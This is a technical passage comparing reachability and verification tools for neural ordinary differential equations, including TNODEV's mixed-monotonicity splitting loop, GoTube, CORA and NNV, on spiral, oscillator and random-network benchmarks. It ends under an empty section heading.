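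JuliaReach is a collection of packages for the Julia programming language. For nonlinear equations, its usual method builds Taylor models with a checked error interval, as Flow\* does, so it gives the same guarantee. The main difference is that Flow\* is a stand-alone program built around Taylor models, while JuliaReach also has a large library of other set representations. A user can convert a finished Taylor model into a zonotope or a box before checking a property, which is sound but may enlarge the set. For a linear equation, the user can also choose a different algorithm.

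GoTube gives up certainty to avoid wrapping. Its input set is a ball, and its output is a larger or smaller ball at each of a list of time points. Distinct trajectories never meet, so the surface of the initial ball always maps to the surface of the reachable set, and the point that ends furthest from the centre's trajectory must have started on the surface. GoTube therefore draws random points from the surface, simulates them, and records the largest distance $\bar m$ from the centre's trajectory. The radius of the output ball is $\mu \bar m$, where the user sets μ slightly above 1. The remaining risk is that some unsampled point travels further than that. Around each sample, GoTube draws a cap on the surface in which this should not happen. The formula for the cap's radius r that Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, give is the positive solution of

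$$\lambda r + \Delta\lambda\, r^2 = \mu \bar m - d,$$

where d is the sample's own distance, λ is a local Lipschitz constant (how fast the distance can change with the starting point), and Δλ is a statistical allowance for variation in λ nearby. A sample that has already travelled almost as far as $\mu \bar m$ gets a tiny cap. GoTube keeps adding samples until the caps cover enough of the surface for the confidence level $1 - \gamma$ that the user chose.

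With γ = 0.01, the sampling has at most a 1 per cent chance of producing a ball that is too small. Some trajectories then leave the ball, and the output does not show this. But errors do not build up, because GoTube computes each ball from trajectories simulated from the start rather than from the previous ball. On a model of a steered car, Gruenbacher and colleagues found that the tubes from Flow\* and two other deterministic tools blew up after about 20 seconds. GoTube's tube was still tight beyond 40 seconds at 99 per cent confidence, using 20,000 samples and an hour of computation. Some applications need less confidence, such as Lemmel and colleagues' use of tubes with γ = 0.2 to decide when an expert should take over from a robot controller in training.

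### Mixed monotonicity

TNODEV's method bounds all trajectories from a box of initial states by simulating one larger system. It generalises a simple case, in which raising one coordinate never lowers the rate of change of another. In that case, a trajectory that starts below another in every coordinate stays below it. The trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of the box therefore enclose all the others, so two ordinary simulations give the tightest possible box around them.

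Few neural networks behave this way. If raising $x_j$ lowers the rate of $x_i$, then $x_i$ falls fastest when $x_j$ is at its upper limit, so the equation for the lower limit of $x_i$ must contain the upper limit of $x_j$. The two simulations therefore become a single simulation of a system with 2n coordinates. *Mixed monotonicity* gives a three-step method for constructing this system.

The first step is to find out how each coordinate can affect the others. TNODEV runs CORA to get a rough flowpipe, then uses interval arithmetic to bound the Jacobian of f over it. For a network $f(x) = W_2 \tanh(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, the Jacobian is $W_2\, D(x)\, W_1$, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with entries $1 - \tanh^2$ of each hidden neuron's input. Over a box, each of these entries stays within some interval between 0 and 1. Multiplying out gives bounds

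$$\underline{J}_{ij} \le \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j} \le \overline{J}_{ij}.$$

The next step builds a *decomposition function* g(p, q). It must equal f(p) when p = q. Its i-th component must never decrease when another coordinate of p rises, and never increase when a coordinate of q rises. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, gives an explicit construction for ordinary functions, and it carries over to differential equations with one change, which is to leave the diagonal of the Jacobian alone:

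$$g_i(p, q) = f_i(\xi) + \sum_{j \ne i} a_{ij}\,(p_j - q_j), \qquad \xi_i = p_i,$$

$$(\xi_j,\, a_{ij}) = \begin{cases} \big(p_j,\ \max(0, -\underline{J}_{ij})\big) & \text{if } \underline{J}_{ij} + \overline{J}_{ij} \ge 0, \\ \big(q_j,\ \max(0, \overline{J}_{ij})\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The vector ξ is different for each i. It takes a coordinate from p if the derivative with respect to that coordinate is never negative, and from q if the derivative is never positive. In both cases $a_{ij}$ is zero. If the bounds allow both signs, the sign of their midpoint determines whether ξ uses p or q, and $a_{ij}$ is just large enough to offset derivatives of the opposite sign.

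The last step is to simulate the lower limits l and the upper limits u together, starting from the corners of the input box:

$$\frac{dl}{dt} = g(l, u), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = g(u, l).$$

The box [l, u] contains every trajectory because no trajectory can cross its limits. When a trajectory x reaches the lower limit of coordinate i, $x_i$ equals $l_i$ and the other coordinates lie between their limits. By the two monotonicity conditions, the rate of change of $x_i$, $f_i(x) = g_i(x, x)$, is then at least $g_i(l, u)$, the rate at which the limit is moving. The same argument works for the upper limits. The diagonal needs no correction because the trajectory and the limit have the same i-th coordinate when they meet.

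The correction can make the bounds much looser. Suppose the rate of $x_1$ is $\tanh(2x_2) - \tanh(x_2)$, which two hidden neurons could produce, and $x_2$ lies in [0, 1]. The true range of the rate is 0 to 0.30. Interval arithmetic puts its derivative between -0.86 and 1.58, so the correction is 0.86 and the computed bounds are [-0.86, 1.06]. Cutting the interval in half gives [-0.08, 0.38] for the lower half and [-0.01, 0.51] for the upper. Together these cover less than a third of the original bounds, because the correction scales with the width of the cell and narrower cells also have tighter derivative bounds.

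Apart from the rough initial flowpipe, each call needs only a Jacobian bound, a decomposition function and one simulation. The construction requires only bounded derivatives, so the ODE block could in principle contain a ReLU, but computing the initial flowpipe with CORA requires smooth dynamics.

### The rotating square again

The system $dx/dt = Ax$ with

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -0.1 & 2 \\ -2 & -0.1 \end{bmatrix}$$

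turns a square while slowly shrinking it. Its Jacobian is A everywhere, so no derivative changes sign and there are no corrections. The rate of $x_1$ rises with $x_2$, but the rate of $x_2$ falls as $x_1$ rises, so the equations for the limits of $x_2$ swap the limits of $x_1$:

$$\frac{dl_1}{dt} = -0.1\,l_1 + 2\,l_2, \qquad \frac{dl_2}{dt} = -2\,u_1 - 0.1\,l_2,$$

$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = -0.1\,u_1 + 2\,u_2, \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = -2\,l_1 - 0.1\,u_2.$$

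Subtracting the lower limits from the upper ones gives equations for the widths $w_i = u_i - l_i$:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = -0.1\,w_1 + 2\,w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 2\,w_1 - 0.1\,w_2.$$

The -2 in the original system has become +2. For a square, both widths equal the same w, and the equations reduce to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 1.9\,w, \qquad w(t) = w(0)\,e^{1.9t}.$$

By t = 1 the box is about 6.7 times as wide as at the start, so an initial square with sides of 0.4 gets a box 2.67 wide. The true set is then a tilted square with sides of 0.36, and the smallest upright box around it is 0.48 wide.

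After a full turn, at t = π, the half-width is 78. In the earlier version of this example, repeated boxing approached the same value as the time steps got shorter. The simulation in effect encloses the set in a new upright box at every instant.

The excess comes from the rotation, in which $x_2$ raises the rate of $x_1$ while $x_1$ lowers the rate of $x_2$. Strong coupling alone would not cause it. If the -2 in A were +2, the widths would follow the same equations, but the true set would stretch as fast as the box, and the box would be the tightest possible.

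*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) implements three versions of the method in TIRA, a toolbox for computing reachable boxes. The first covers the whole period in a single step, the second uses intermediate times, and the third works from the boundary of the input set. Intermediate times allow tighter Jacobian bounds over each shorter time interval, which can reduce the corrections in a nonlinear system. They do not help with the rotating square because it has no corrections.

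### TNODEV's loop

TNODEV compensates for wide boxes by computing many small ones. The user supplies an input box, a property of the state at the final time, and limits on iterations and running time. Suppose the input is the square with sides of 0.4, and the property requires each coordinate at t = 1 to lie within 0.8 of where the square's centre ends up. The true reachable set extends only 0.24 from that point, so the property holds.

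TNODEV first looks for a counterexample by simulating trajectories from the corners of the input box, its centre and some random points inside it. If any trajectory violates the property, TNODEV returns FALSIFIED along with that trajectory. Here it finds none, so it places the whole box in a queue of cells and begins to compute bounds.

The bound for the full square reaches 1.34 from the centre's final position, which is too far. TNODEV cuts the square into left and right halves and queues both. Each half's bound reaches 1.09, which is also too far, so TNODEV cuts each half into a top and a bottom square. The bounds for these four squares reach 0.79, and all four pass. The queue is then empty, and TNODEV returns SAFE.

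If the iterations or the time run out first, the verdict is UNKNOWN, but the property is still proven on the part of the input set covered by cells that have passed. Sayed and colleagues search for counterexamples only once, before the loop. If the samples miss a real violation, the cell that contains it can never pass. The loop then keeps splitting cells around the violating input until it reaches the iteration or time limit, and returns UNKNOWN even though the property is false.

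For a box-shaped safe region, the check compares the limits of each coordinate. For a classifier, it tests whether the correct class always scores higher than every other class. The cells are independent, so TNODEV distributes them over several processor cores. It also accepts networks with discrete layers, using NNV's star methods for those layers, but does not yet split the input of such networks.

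### Counting the bounding calls

The example needed 7 bounding calls for 4 verified cells, and the same relation holds for every completed proof. The loop begins with one cell, and each cut replaces one cell with two, so reaching m cells takes m - 1 cuts. A cut happens only after a call whose result failed the check. There are therefore m - 1 failed calls, plus one successful call for each of the m final cells:

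$$(m - 1) + m = 2m - 1.$$

All fourteen SAFE results in the TNODEV paper fit this formula, from 3 iterations for 2 verified cells to 2,037 iterations for 1,019. The published pseudocode counts a whole batch of cells as one iteration, but the reported numbers evidently count each cell separately. So in a long proof, nearly half the work goes into computing bounds that turn out to be too loose to verify a cell.

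With the paper's budget of 5,000 iterations, a finished proof can have at most 2,500 verified cells. That is plenty in two dimensions, but in twelve, halving every side once produces 4,096 cells and takes 8,191 calls. A verifier for larger systems therefore has to cut only the sides that matter to the proof.

### Choosing which side to cut

TNODEV offers three rules for choosing which side of a cell to cut. The *naive* rule cuts the widest side, which requires no extra computation because the program already has the widths. It works well when the coordinates have similar scales and similar effects, and in the rotating example it makes the cuts described above. But it can make many cuts along a wide coordinate that hardly affects the result.

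The second rule, *most-sensitive-input-radius* or MSIR, weighs each width by its influence. With $r_i$ for half the cell's width in coordinate i, the score is

$$s_i = r_i \cdot \max_k\, \max\big(|\underline{J}_{ki}|,\, |\overline{J}_{ki}|\big),$$

and TNODEV cuts the coordinate with the highest score. Take a cell with half-widths of 0.2 and 0.1, where the largest derivative with respect to the first coordinate is 0.5 and with respect to the second is 3. The scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so MSIR cuts the second coordinate, whereas the naive rule would cut the first. Each decision costs one pass of interval arithmetic through the network's Jacobian, which takes very little time compared with a bounding call.

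MSIR is still a rough guide. It measures the rate of change at one moment, not what accumulates by the final time, so it can give too low a score to a coordinate that acts mainly through others. Because it uses absolute values, it also gives a strongly damped coordinate a high score, even though damping shrinks the set. Sayed and colleagues nonetheless recommend it as the default because it never needed more iterations than the naive rule on their six benchmarks with splitting, and it took less time on five of them.

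*Interval-norm-gradient*, or ING, tests the bounds themselves. Let w be the sum of the widths of the output box. For each coordinate j, TNODEV moves the whole cell by a small distance δ along j without changing its size, computes the bounds again, and estimates

$$g_j \approx \frac{w(\text{moved cell}) - w(\text{cell})}{\delta}.$$

It then cuts the coordinate with the largest $|g_j|$. Each decision takes n extra bounding calls, so a complete proof needs

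$$(2m - 1) + n(m - 1)$$

calls in total. For 32 verified cells in twelve dimensions, that is 435 calls instead of 63. ING can still come out ahead if it finds much better cuts.

ING has a deeper problem, which is that it measures how the output width changes when the cell moves, while a cut makes the cell narrower. In a linear system the output width doesn't depend on where the cell is, so every $g_j$ is zero, and where to cut depends on rounding error or the order of the coordinates. If every tie in the rotating example goes to the first coordinate, TNODEV cuts the square into ever thinner vertical strips of full height. However thin the strips get, the bounds for the outermost ones always exceed 0.84, so the loop never proves the limit of 0.8 that four small squares were enough to prove. This may be why ING used its whole budget on the linear spiral benchmark, a failure that Sayed and colleagues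 attribute to poor local estimates.

### Proving the property on a residual network

An indirect route avoids computing a tight reachable set for the neural ODE. A residual network adds the output of a block to the block's input, so one such block computes u + f(u). This is also what a numerical solver gets if it covers the time from 0 to 1 in a single, very crude step. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, bound the difference between the two models and use the bound to transfer a proof from one to the other. By Taylor's theorem,

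$$x(1) = u + f(u) + \int_0^1 (1 - s)\, f'(x(s))\, f(x(s))\, ds,$$

where f′ is the Jacobian of f. The weights 1 - s add up to 1/2, so the integral is a weighted average of the values of $\tfrac12 f'(x) f(x)$ along the trajectory. Any convex set that contains these values for every state on every trajectory also contains the error. A network verifier can then compute the outputs of the residual network, and adding the error set to them gives a sound enclosure for the neural ODE. If the enlarged set satisfies the property, so does the neural ODE. Subtracting the error set transfers a proof in the opposite direction.

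For the one-dimensional system $dx/dt = -\tanh(x)$ with inputs in [0.4, 0.6], the residual network's outputs lie between 0.020 and 0.063, while the neural ODE ends between 0.151 and 0.232. These ranges do not overlap, so the bound depends heavily on the error set. The error lies between 0.073 and 0.191, and adding it to the residual network's range gives [0.093, 0.254], which contains the true range but is about twice as wide. The method also requires the final time to be 1, since the residual network has nothing that corresponds to other times. Computing the error bound requires an enclosure of every state that the neural ODE visits between times 0 and 1, so the user still has to run a reachability tool on the differential equation first, though a rough enclosure may be enough.

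### The tools side by side

Sayed and colleagues describe TNODEV as the first sound neural ODE verifier with a built-in loop for splitting the input. Their survey includes ModelVerification.jl, a Julia toolbox that supports neural ODEs and several kinds of conventional network, but omits Flow\*, JuliaReach and GAINS. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, by Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, presents GAINS, which is built around a solver restricted to discrete step sizes. GAINS arranges the solver's possible trajectories in a graph and propagates bounds through it.

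The last column of the table covers automatic splitting of the input after a failed proof. A user can still split the input by hand and run any of these tools on the pieces.

| Tool or method | Set shape | Guarantee | Automatic splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNVODE and NNV 2.0 | Star sets, with zonotopes in nonlinear ODE blocks | Sound | No |
| CORA | Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes | Sound | No |
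| Flow\* | Taylor models | Sound | No |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models for nonlinear equations | Sound | No |
| ModelVerification.jl | Several | Sound | No |
| GoTube | Balls at chosen time points | Holds with confidence 1 - γ | No |
| TIRA with mixed monotonicity | Boxes | Sound | No |
| Residual network plus error bound | Zonotopes | Sound, for a final time of 1 | No |
| TNODEV | Boxes | Sound | Yes, except for networks with discrete layers |

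## The two-dimensional spirals

The smallest benchmark has two states, and its trajectories circle the origin while drifting inwards. Sayed and colleagues trace one version to the 2018 paper by Chen, Rubanova and colleagues that popularised neural ODEs, and a second, linear version to the NNVODE paper. The spiral itself comes from *ode_demo.py*, a demonstration script in Chen's code repository. The script simulates

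$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -0.1\,x_1^3 - 2\,x_2^3, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = 2\,x_1^3 - 0.1\,x_2^3$$

from the point (2, 0) for 25 units of time and trains a neural ODE to reproduce the resulting curve. Its network has 50 hidden tanh neurons and receives the cubes of the two coordinates as input.

The verification benchmarks use smaller networks, with ten hidden neurons and no cubes. The nonlinear variant is

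$$\frac{dx}{dt} = W_2 \tanh(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

and the linear variant leaves out the tanh:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = W_2 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Ax + b, \qquad A = W_2 W_1, \quad b = W_2 b_1 + b_2.$$

Without the tanh, the two layers collapse into one affine function, and the network's 52 weights and biases reduce to six numbers, four in A and two in b. The tanh prevents this by making the slope of each hidden neuron depend on x.

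### Ten seconds in 2022

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran four tools on both variants over 10 seconds, with three sizes of initial set. The times are in seconds:

| Variant | Input uncertainty | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 4.0 | no result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Linear | 0.05 | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Linear | 0.1 | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
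| Tanh | 0.01 | over 7,200 | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Tanh | 0.05 | over 7,200 | 106.7 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| Tanh | 0.1 | over 7,200 | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |

The size of the initial set makes almost no difference to run time, except that JuliaReach took longest on the smallest set in both variants. A smaller set should not be harder to enclose. Julia compiles code when it first runs, so compilation may account for the extra seconds if the smallest set was run first. In that case, JuliaReach and NNVODE took nearly the same time on both variants.

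Adding the tanh made both tools about six times slower. NNVODE had to switch from the matrix exponential to CORA, which linearises the network again at every time step.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also switched methods in JuliaReach, using its default algorithm on the linear variant and Taylor models on the nonlinear one. For the Taylor models, they chose polynomials of order 5 in time and order 1 in the initial state, so each coordinate needs at most 18 coefficients.

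Flow\* had to do much more computation. On the linear variant it used order 8 and steps of 0.01 seconds, but the state of a linear system depends linearly on its initial state, so at most 25 of the 165 possible coefficients are nonzero. On the tanh variant, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues shortened the step to 0.002 seconds and allowed orders from 6 to 20. A full polynomial in time and two initial coordinates has 84 coefficients at order 6 and 1,771 at order 20. To finish all 5,000 steps within two hours, Flow\* had to process such polynomials in an average of at most 1.44 seconds per step. These settings make the timeout weak evidence against Taylor models in general, and JuliaReach finished with a low-order version. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also say that they were not experts in every tool and tried only three to five parameter combinations per benchmark.

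GoTube's failure on the easier, linear system is odd, because it simulates trajectories and a linear equation is no harder to simulate than a nonlinear one. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no reason. One possible cause is the quadratic equation for the radius of the cap around each sample. The coefficient of its squared term, Δλ, allows for variation in the sensitivity to the starting point. A linear system has no such variation, so Δλ is zero. The equation is then easy to solve, but a program that uses the standard quadratic formula would divide zero by zero.

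The 2022 paper shows tightness in plots but does not measure it. JuliaReach produced the smallest sets on every benchmark in that comparison except the linear spiral. On the linear spiral, NNVODE's sets are exact at each time point, so no sound tool can produce smaller ones at those times. GoTube's sets were the largest in most cases, partly because the chosen setting, μ = 1.5, makes each ball's radius 50 per cent larger than the greatest distance any sample reached. In two dimensions, this alone multiplies the area by 2.25.

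### A larger initial set in 2026

For both spirals, Sayed and colleagues use

$$X_{in} = [1.8,\, 2.2] \times [-0.2,\, 0.2], \qquad X_s = [-2,\, 0.1] \times [1.2,\, 5],$$

where $X_s$ is the safe set that must contain the final state. They chose the safe set themselves and describe the initial set as following the 2022 setup.

However, the half-width is 0.2 in 2026, against 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in 2022, so the new set has at least four times the area of any of the old ones. The centre may well be the same. The 2022 paper lists only sizes, but the demonstration script starts at (2, 0). Reading the old 0.1 as a fraction of that starting value wouldn't explain the difference in size, because it would give a half-width of 0.2 for the first coordinate but zero for the second.

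The final times probably differ too. Sayed and colleagues give none for the spiral in the TNODEV paper, but their slides from December 2025 use 1 second for the same tanh system. The published results also point to a short horizon, as a simple stand-in for the learned network shows. Removing the cubes from the demonstration's equations gives

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -0.1\,x_1 - 2\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = 2\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2,$$

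which is the rotating square of the earlier sections turning the other way. A trajectory from (2, 0) reaches (-0.75, 1.65) after 1 second, inside the safe set. After 10 seconds it is at (0.30, 0.67), well below the required 1.2. TNODEV proved the property, so if the learned spirals resemble this one, the final time can't have been 10 seconds.

The 2022 and 2026 runtimes are unsuitable for measuring progress because NNVODE's 46-second run covered a longer period, from a smaller initial set, on an older computer.

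### One call on the tanh spiral

Sayed and colleagues then timed a single reachability call from the full initial set:

| Tool | Set | Geometric mean width | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | Box | 2.031 | 0.30 |
| NNV 2.0 | Star set | 0.507 | 4.20 |
| CORA | Zonotope | 0.467 | 24.99 |

TNODEV was 14 times faster than NNV 2.0 and 83 times faster than CORA. However, its box was about four times as wide as either of their sets, with 16 times the area of NNV 2.0's set and 19 times the area of CORA's.

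The order of the last two rows is uncertain because Sayed and colleagues measured the two tools' sets differently. For CORA they computed the volume of the zonotope, while for NNV 2.0 they used the smallest upright box around the star set. In the stand-in system, the true set after 1 second is a tilted square with sides of 0.36, and the smallest upright box around it is 0.48 wide. If the tanh spiral is similar, NNV 2.0's 0.507 is about 6 per cent above the best possible value of 0.48, and CORA's 0.467 is nearly 30 per cent above its best possible value of 0.36. NNV 2.0 may therefore have computed the tighter set.

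Most of the excess width of TNODEV's box comes from mixed monotonicity, which in effect encloses the set in a new upright box at every instant as it turns. Sayed and colleagues attribute the width to rotation, because an upright box has to contain a set that the dynamics have turned, but this is only part of the explanation. Enclosing a tilted square in an upright box once makes it at most 41 per cent wider, whereas TNODEV's box is four times as wide as NNV 2.0's. NNV 2.0's figure is already the width of an upright box that contains every trajectory, so the shape itself accounts for little of the excess.

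In the stand-in, this widens the box from 0.4 to 2.67 in 1 second, not far from the measured 2.031. After 10 seconds the box would be about 71 million wide. TNODEV can therefore analyse part of a turn in one call, but for a spiral that turns this fast, a single call over the 2022 horizon would produce a box too wide to be useful.

The December 2025 slides contain a more direct test of this explanation. They compare three ways of applying mixed monotonicity to the tanh spiral over 1 second:

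| Method | Size | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 1.61 | 19.64 |
| CORA, boundary only | 1.15 | 70.83 |
| NNV 2.0 | 1.71 | 17.25 |
| Mixed monotonicity, single step | 24.59 | 0.66 |
| Mixed monotonicity, intermediate times | 24.59 | 63.13 |
| Mixed monotonicity, boundary only | 12.05 | 2.84 |

The sizes have no stated unit but appear to be relative areas. The single-step box is 14 times as large as NNV 2.0's set here, which is close to the ratio of 16 by area in the later paper.

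Using intermediate times took nearly 100 times as long as a single step and left the size of the box unchanged to two decimals. If loose derivative bounds had caused much of the excess, the box should have shrunk, so rotation is the better explanation.

Working from the boundary halved the size and still took less than 3 seconds. The trajectories that start on the four edges of the initial square enclose all the others, so it is enough to bound the trajectories from each edge. Because an edge has no width, rotation enlarges its box less than the box for the whole square. In the stand-in, the box for one edge is about half as wide after 1 second as the box for the whole square. Using the boundary also improved CORA's results, but increased its runtime from about 20 to 71 seconds.

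The slides claim that single-step mixed monotonicity is 25 times faster than CORA and 6 times faster than NNV 2.0, but the times in the table give ratios of 30 and 26. The later paper's ratio against NNV 2.0 is 14. These ratios support a speedup of about one order of magnitude but no precise figure.

### Proving the property by splitting

A box about 2 wide doesn't fit in the safe set, which is 2.1 wide in its first coordinate, unless it happens to land almost exactly in the middle. TNODEV therefore had to split the initial set on both variants. It used the naive rule, which cuts the widest side, the MSIR rule, which weighs each width by its influence, and the ING rule, which tests how the bounds change when a cell moves:

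| Variant | Rule | Iterations | Verified cells | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Naive | 31 | 16 | SAFE | 6.79 s |
| Linear | MSIR | 29 | 15 | SAFE | 6.50 s |
| Linear | ING | 5,000 | 242 | UNKNOWN | 13.16 min |
| Tanh | Naive | 5 | 3 | SAFE | 15.60 s |
| Tanh | MSIR | 3 | 2 | SAFE | 10.78 s |
| Tanh | ING | 11 | 6 | SAFE | 46.96 s |

The stand-in reproduces the first row exactly. At 1 second its centre is 0.45 above the lower limit of 1.2 for $x_2$, and this limit determines every cut. If the naive rule cuts the first coordinate whenever a cell is square, all cells fail until there are eight, and then three pass. The other five become ten smaller squares, of which eight pass. The last two lie near the corner (1.8, 0.2), whose trajectory ends lowest, and further cuts turn them into five verified cells. The total is 16 cells and 31 calls. This match is consistent with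 a learned spiral close to the stand-in and a final time of 1 second, though one matching count can't establish the network's weights.

The tanh variant needed far fewer cells, at least partly because its first box was narrower than the stand-in's 2.67, but it took longer to prove. Three iterations with MSIR took 10.78 seconds, about 3.6 seconds each, whereas Sayed and colleagues timed a single call on the same system at 0.30 seconds. The total also includes the search for counterexamples, and Sayed and colleagues don't break it down further. A user who multiplies the single-call time by the expected number of cells would therefore badly underestimate the runtime.

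On the linear variant, ING had only rounding error to guide its cuts. After 5,000 iterations it had verified 242 cells and had 4,517 in the queue. In the stand-in, cutting only one coordinate would never verify any cell, so ING presumably cut both, but in no useful order. On the tanh variant, the output width varies with the cell's position, which gives ING something to measure. ING finished on this variant, but with twice as many cells as the naive rule.

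The linear variant did not need splitting. The matrix exponential gives the smallest axis-aligned box around the true final set, and that box lies within a box-shaped safe set whenever the true set does. TNODEV proved that the true set lies within the safe set, so one call using the matrix exponential would have been enough. Sayed and colleagues already use this method for the linear ODE blocks in their image classifiers. NNV 2.0's exact star set would also have proved the property without splitting.

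A single NNV 2.0 call would probably be enough for the tanh variant too. MSIR's proof needed only two cells, and both cells' boxes fitted in the safe set, though they must have been much wider than NNV 2.0's set. Sayed and colleagues report no NNV 2.0 run on this property, but NNV 2.0's single call took 4.20 seconds, less than half the time of TNODEV's fastest proof.

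## How cost grows with dimension in damped oscillators and random networks

The spirals have only two states. To see how runtime depends on the number of states, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also tested three models of a damped oscillator, with up to two extra coordinates, and six networks with random weights. These models have at most five states in each ODE block, but their runtimes range from 3 seconds to over 2 hours.

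### Why neural ODEs get extra coordinates

Trajectories of dx/dt = f(x) never cross, and this limits what a neural ODE can compute. With a single state, trajectories are points moving along a line, and they stay in the same order. Such a model cannot compute u², because the inputs -1 and 1 would have to end at the same point. One extra coordinate a, starting at 0, removes the obstacle:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = x^2.$$

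Here x keeps the value u, and a reaches u² at time 1. A final layer can then output a and drop x. The trajectories from (-1, 0) and (1, 0) never meet in the plane, although their second coordinates are always equal.

The oscillator models use a variant in which a trained first layer computes every starting coordinate from the two input numbers, giving 2, 3 or 4 coordinates depending on the model. An ODE block with two hidden layers of 20 neurons then transforms these coordinates, and a last layer maps the result back to two numbers. Position and velocity already describe a damped oscillator completely, so the extra coordinates serve mainly to test scaling.

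The first layer is an affine map, so a two-dimensional box of inputs enters the block as a flat parallelogram, even when the block has four states. The extra dimensions therefore don't enlarge the input set, and any extra computation happens inside the block.

### Fixed or adaptive, zonotope or polynomial

NNVODE relies on CORA for nonlinear blocks, and the 2022 paper compares four of CORA's settings on the oscillator over 1 second. The times are in seconds:

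| States | Fixed, zonotopes | Adaptive, zonotopes | Fixed, polynomial zonotopes | Adaptive, polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.0 | 574.5 | 201.7 | 654.0 |
| 3 | 146.4 | 4,205.0 | 1,573.9 | 3,440.9 |
| 4 | 441.0 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

The user can fix CORA's parameters, such as the time step, or use adaptive settings, where CORA sets them during the run by estimating the errors they would cause. Adaptive settings suit a user who knows little about the system, but the estimates take time, and CORA may use shorter steps than a person would choose. The table does not include the time spent finding good fixed settings.

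Polynomial zonotopes address a different source of error. The ordinary method keeps the linear part of f and puts everything else into a box. The polynomial method also keeps the quadratic part, which bends the set, and only the error beyond that goes into a box. In the earlier one-dimensional example, dx/dt = -tanh(x) near x = 0.5, the bound on the neglected part was 0.0076. Keeping the quadratic term leaves a third-order error of at most

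$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 1.14 \times 0.14^3 \approx 0.0005,$$

about a fifteenth as much.

The choice of setting made almost no difference to the result on the oscillator. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets for both models they finished, but the final sets are a few hundredths wide, and the four outlines separate only in close-ups whose vertical axes span about 0.0002. The sets are therefore less than 1 per cent narrower, while the runtime is 19 times as long with two states and 24 times as long with three. Fixed-step zonotopes were also the only setting that finished all three models, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used them for nonlinear blocks in all their later experiments.

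Splitting the input might have been a better use of the time. A 4 × 4 grid makes each cell a quarter as wide as the full input, which cuts the linearisation error by up to a factor of 16. Running fixed-step zonotopes on all 16 cells would take about 544 seconds for the two-state model, less than one adaptive polynomial run. With four states, the input still has only two dimensions to split, so 16 cells are still enough and the runs would take about 7,060 seconds, just inside the two-hour limit.

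### Are the oscillator's ODE blocks linear?

The paper's architecture table lists all three layers inside the oscillator's ODE block as "fc", for fully connected, with no activation. It uses the same label for the linear spiral and "tanh" for the nonlinear one. If the table is taken literally, the blocks are linear, and NNVODE could have solved all three models exactly with a matrix exponential.

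The text treats the blocks as nonlinear, introducing the experiment as a comparison of methods for nonlinear neural ODEs and citing the oscillator in its conclusion as an example of how poorly nonlinear reachability scales. But the blocks could still be linear, because an oscillator with friction proportional to its speed obeys a linear equation. Linear blocks would explain why the four sets are nearly identical, since the polynomial terms would have no curvature to capture, but so would a small input set and a gently curved f.

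The published description does not specify whether the blocks are linear. If they are, the runtimes still measure how the nonlinear procedures slow down as states are added, but the tightness comparison does not show how much polynomial zonotopes help on nonlinear dynamics.

### Six random networks

There is no such doubt about the random networks, which have tanh in every layer. Each consists of a discrete layer, an ODE block with one hidden layer, another discrete layer, an ODE block without a hidden layer, and a final discrete layer. Even the largest, XXL, has only 224 weights and biases. The last three columns give runtimes in seconds for three sizes of input uncertainty:

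| Model | States per block | Inputs | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 2 | 1 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| S | 3 | 2 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| M | 4 | 2 | 59.3 | 42.2 | 37.6 |
| L | 4 | 3 | 61.8 | 41.0 | 72.9 |
| XL | 5 | 3 | 168.3 | 262.4 | 1,226.3 |
| XXL | 5 | 4 | 223.9 | 115.4 | 243.6 |

Going from S to M adds one state and multiplies the runtime by about 3.7 at every uncertainty. Excluding the slow first run on XS, going from two states to three multiplies the runtime by about 3.3. Adding an input affects runtime less. M and L have identical blocks, and their times are close in the first two columns, though L takes nearly twice as long in the third.

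The 57 seconds for XS probably include the time CORA took to derive formulas for the system's derivatives. CORA derives these formulas for each new system and can reuse them in later runs, which would also explain why every model except XL took longer at 0.01 than at 0.02.

XL's runtime rises from 168 to 1,226 seconds as the uncertainty quadruples, while XXL, which has blocks of the same size and one more input, takes only 244 seconds at the widest setting. The number of states can't explain this difference, which must come largely from the weights.

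With fixed settings, most of the calculation in a time step is the same for wide and narrow sets, which is why the size of the initial set hardly affected the spirals. But CORA has to repeat part of a step whenever its estimate of the region the trajectories will cross is too small. If XL's first block stretches the set, the second block starts with a much wider one, and more estimates may fail. The paper doesn't report how many attempts were needed, so this is only a possible explanation. It also tests just one random network of each size, and another XL with different weights might behave like XXL.

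### Where the growth comes from

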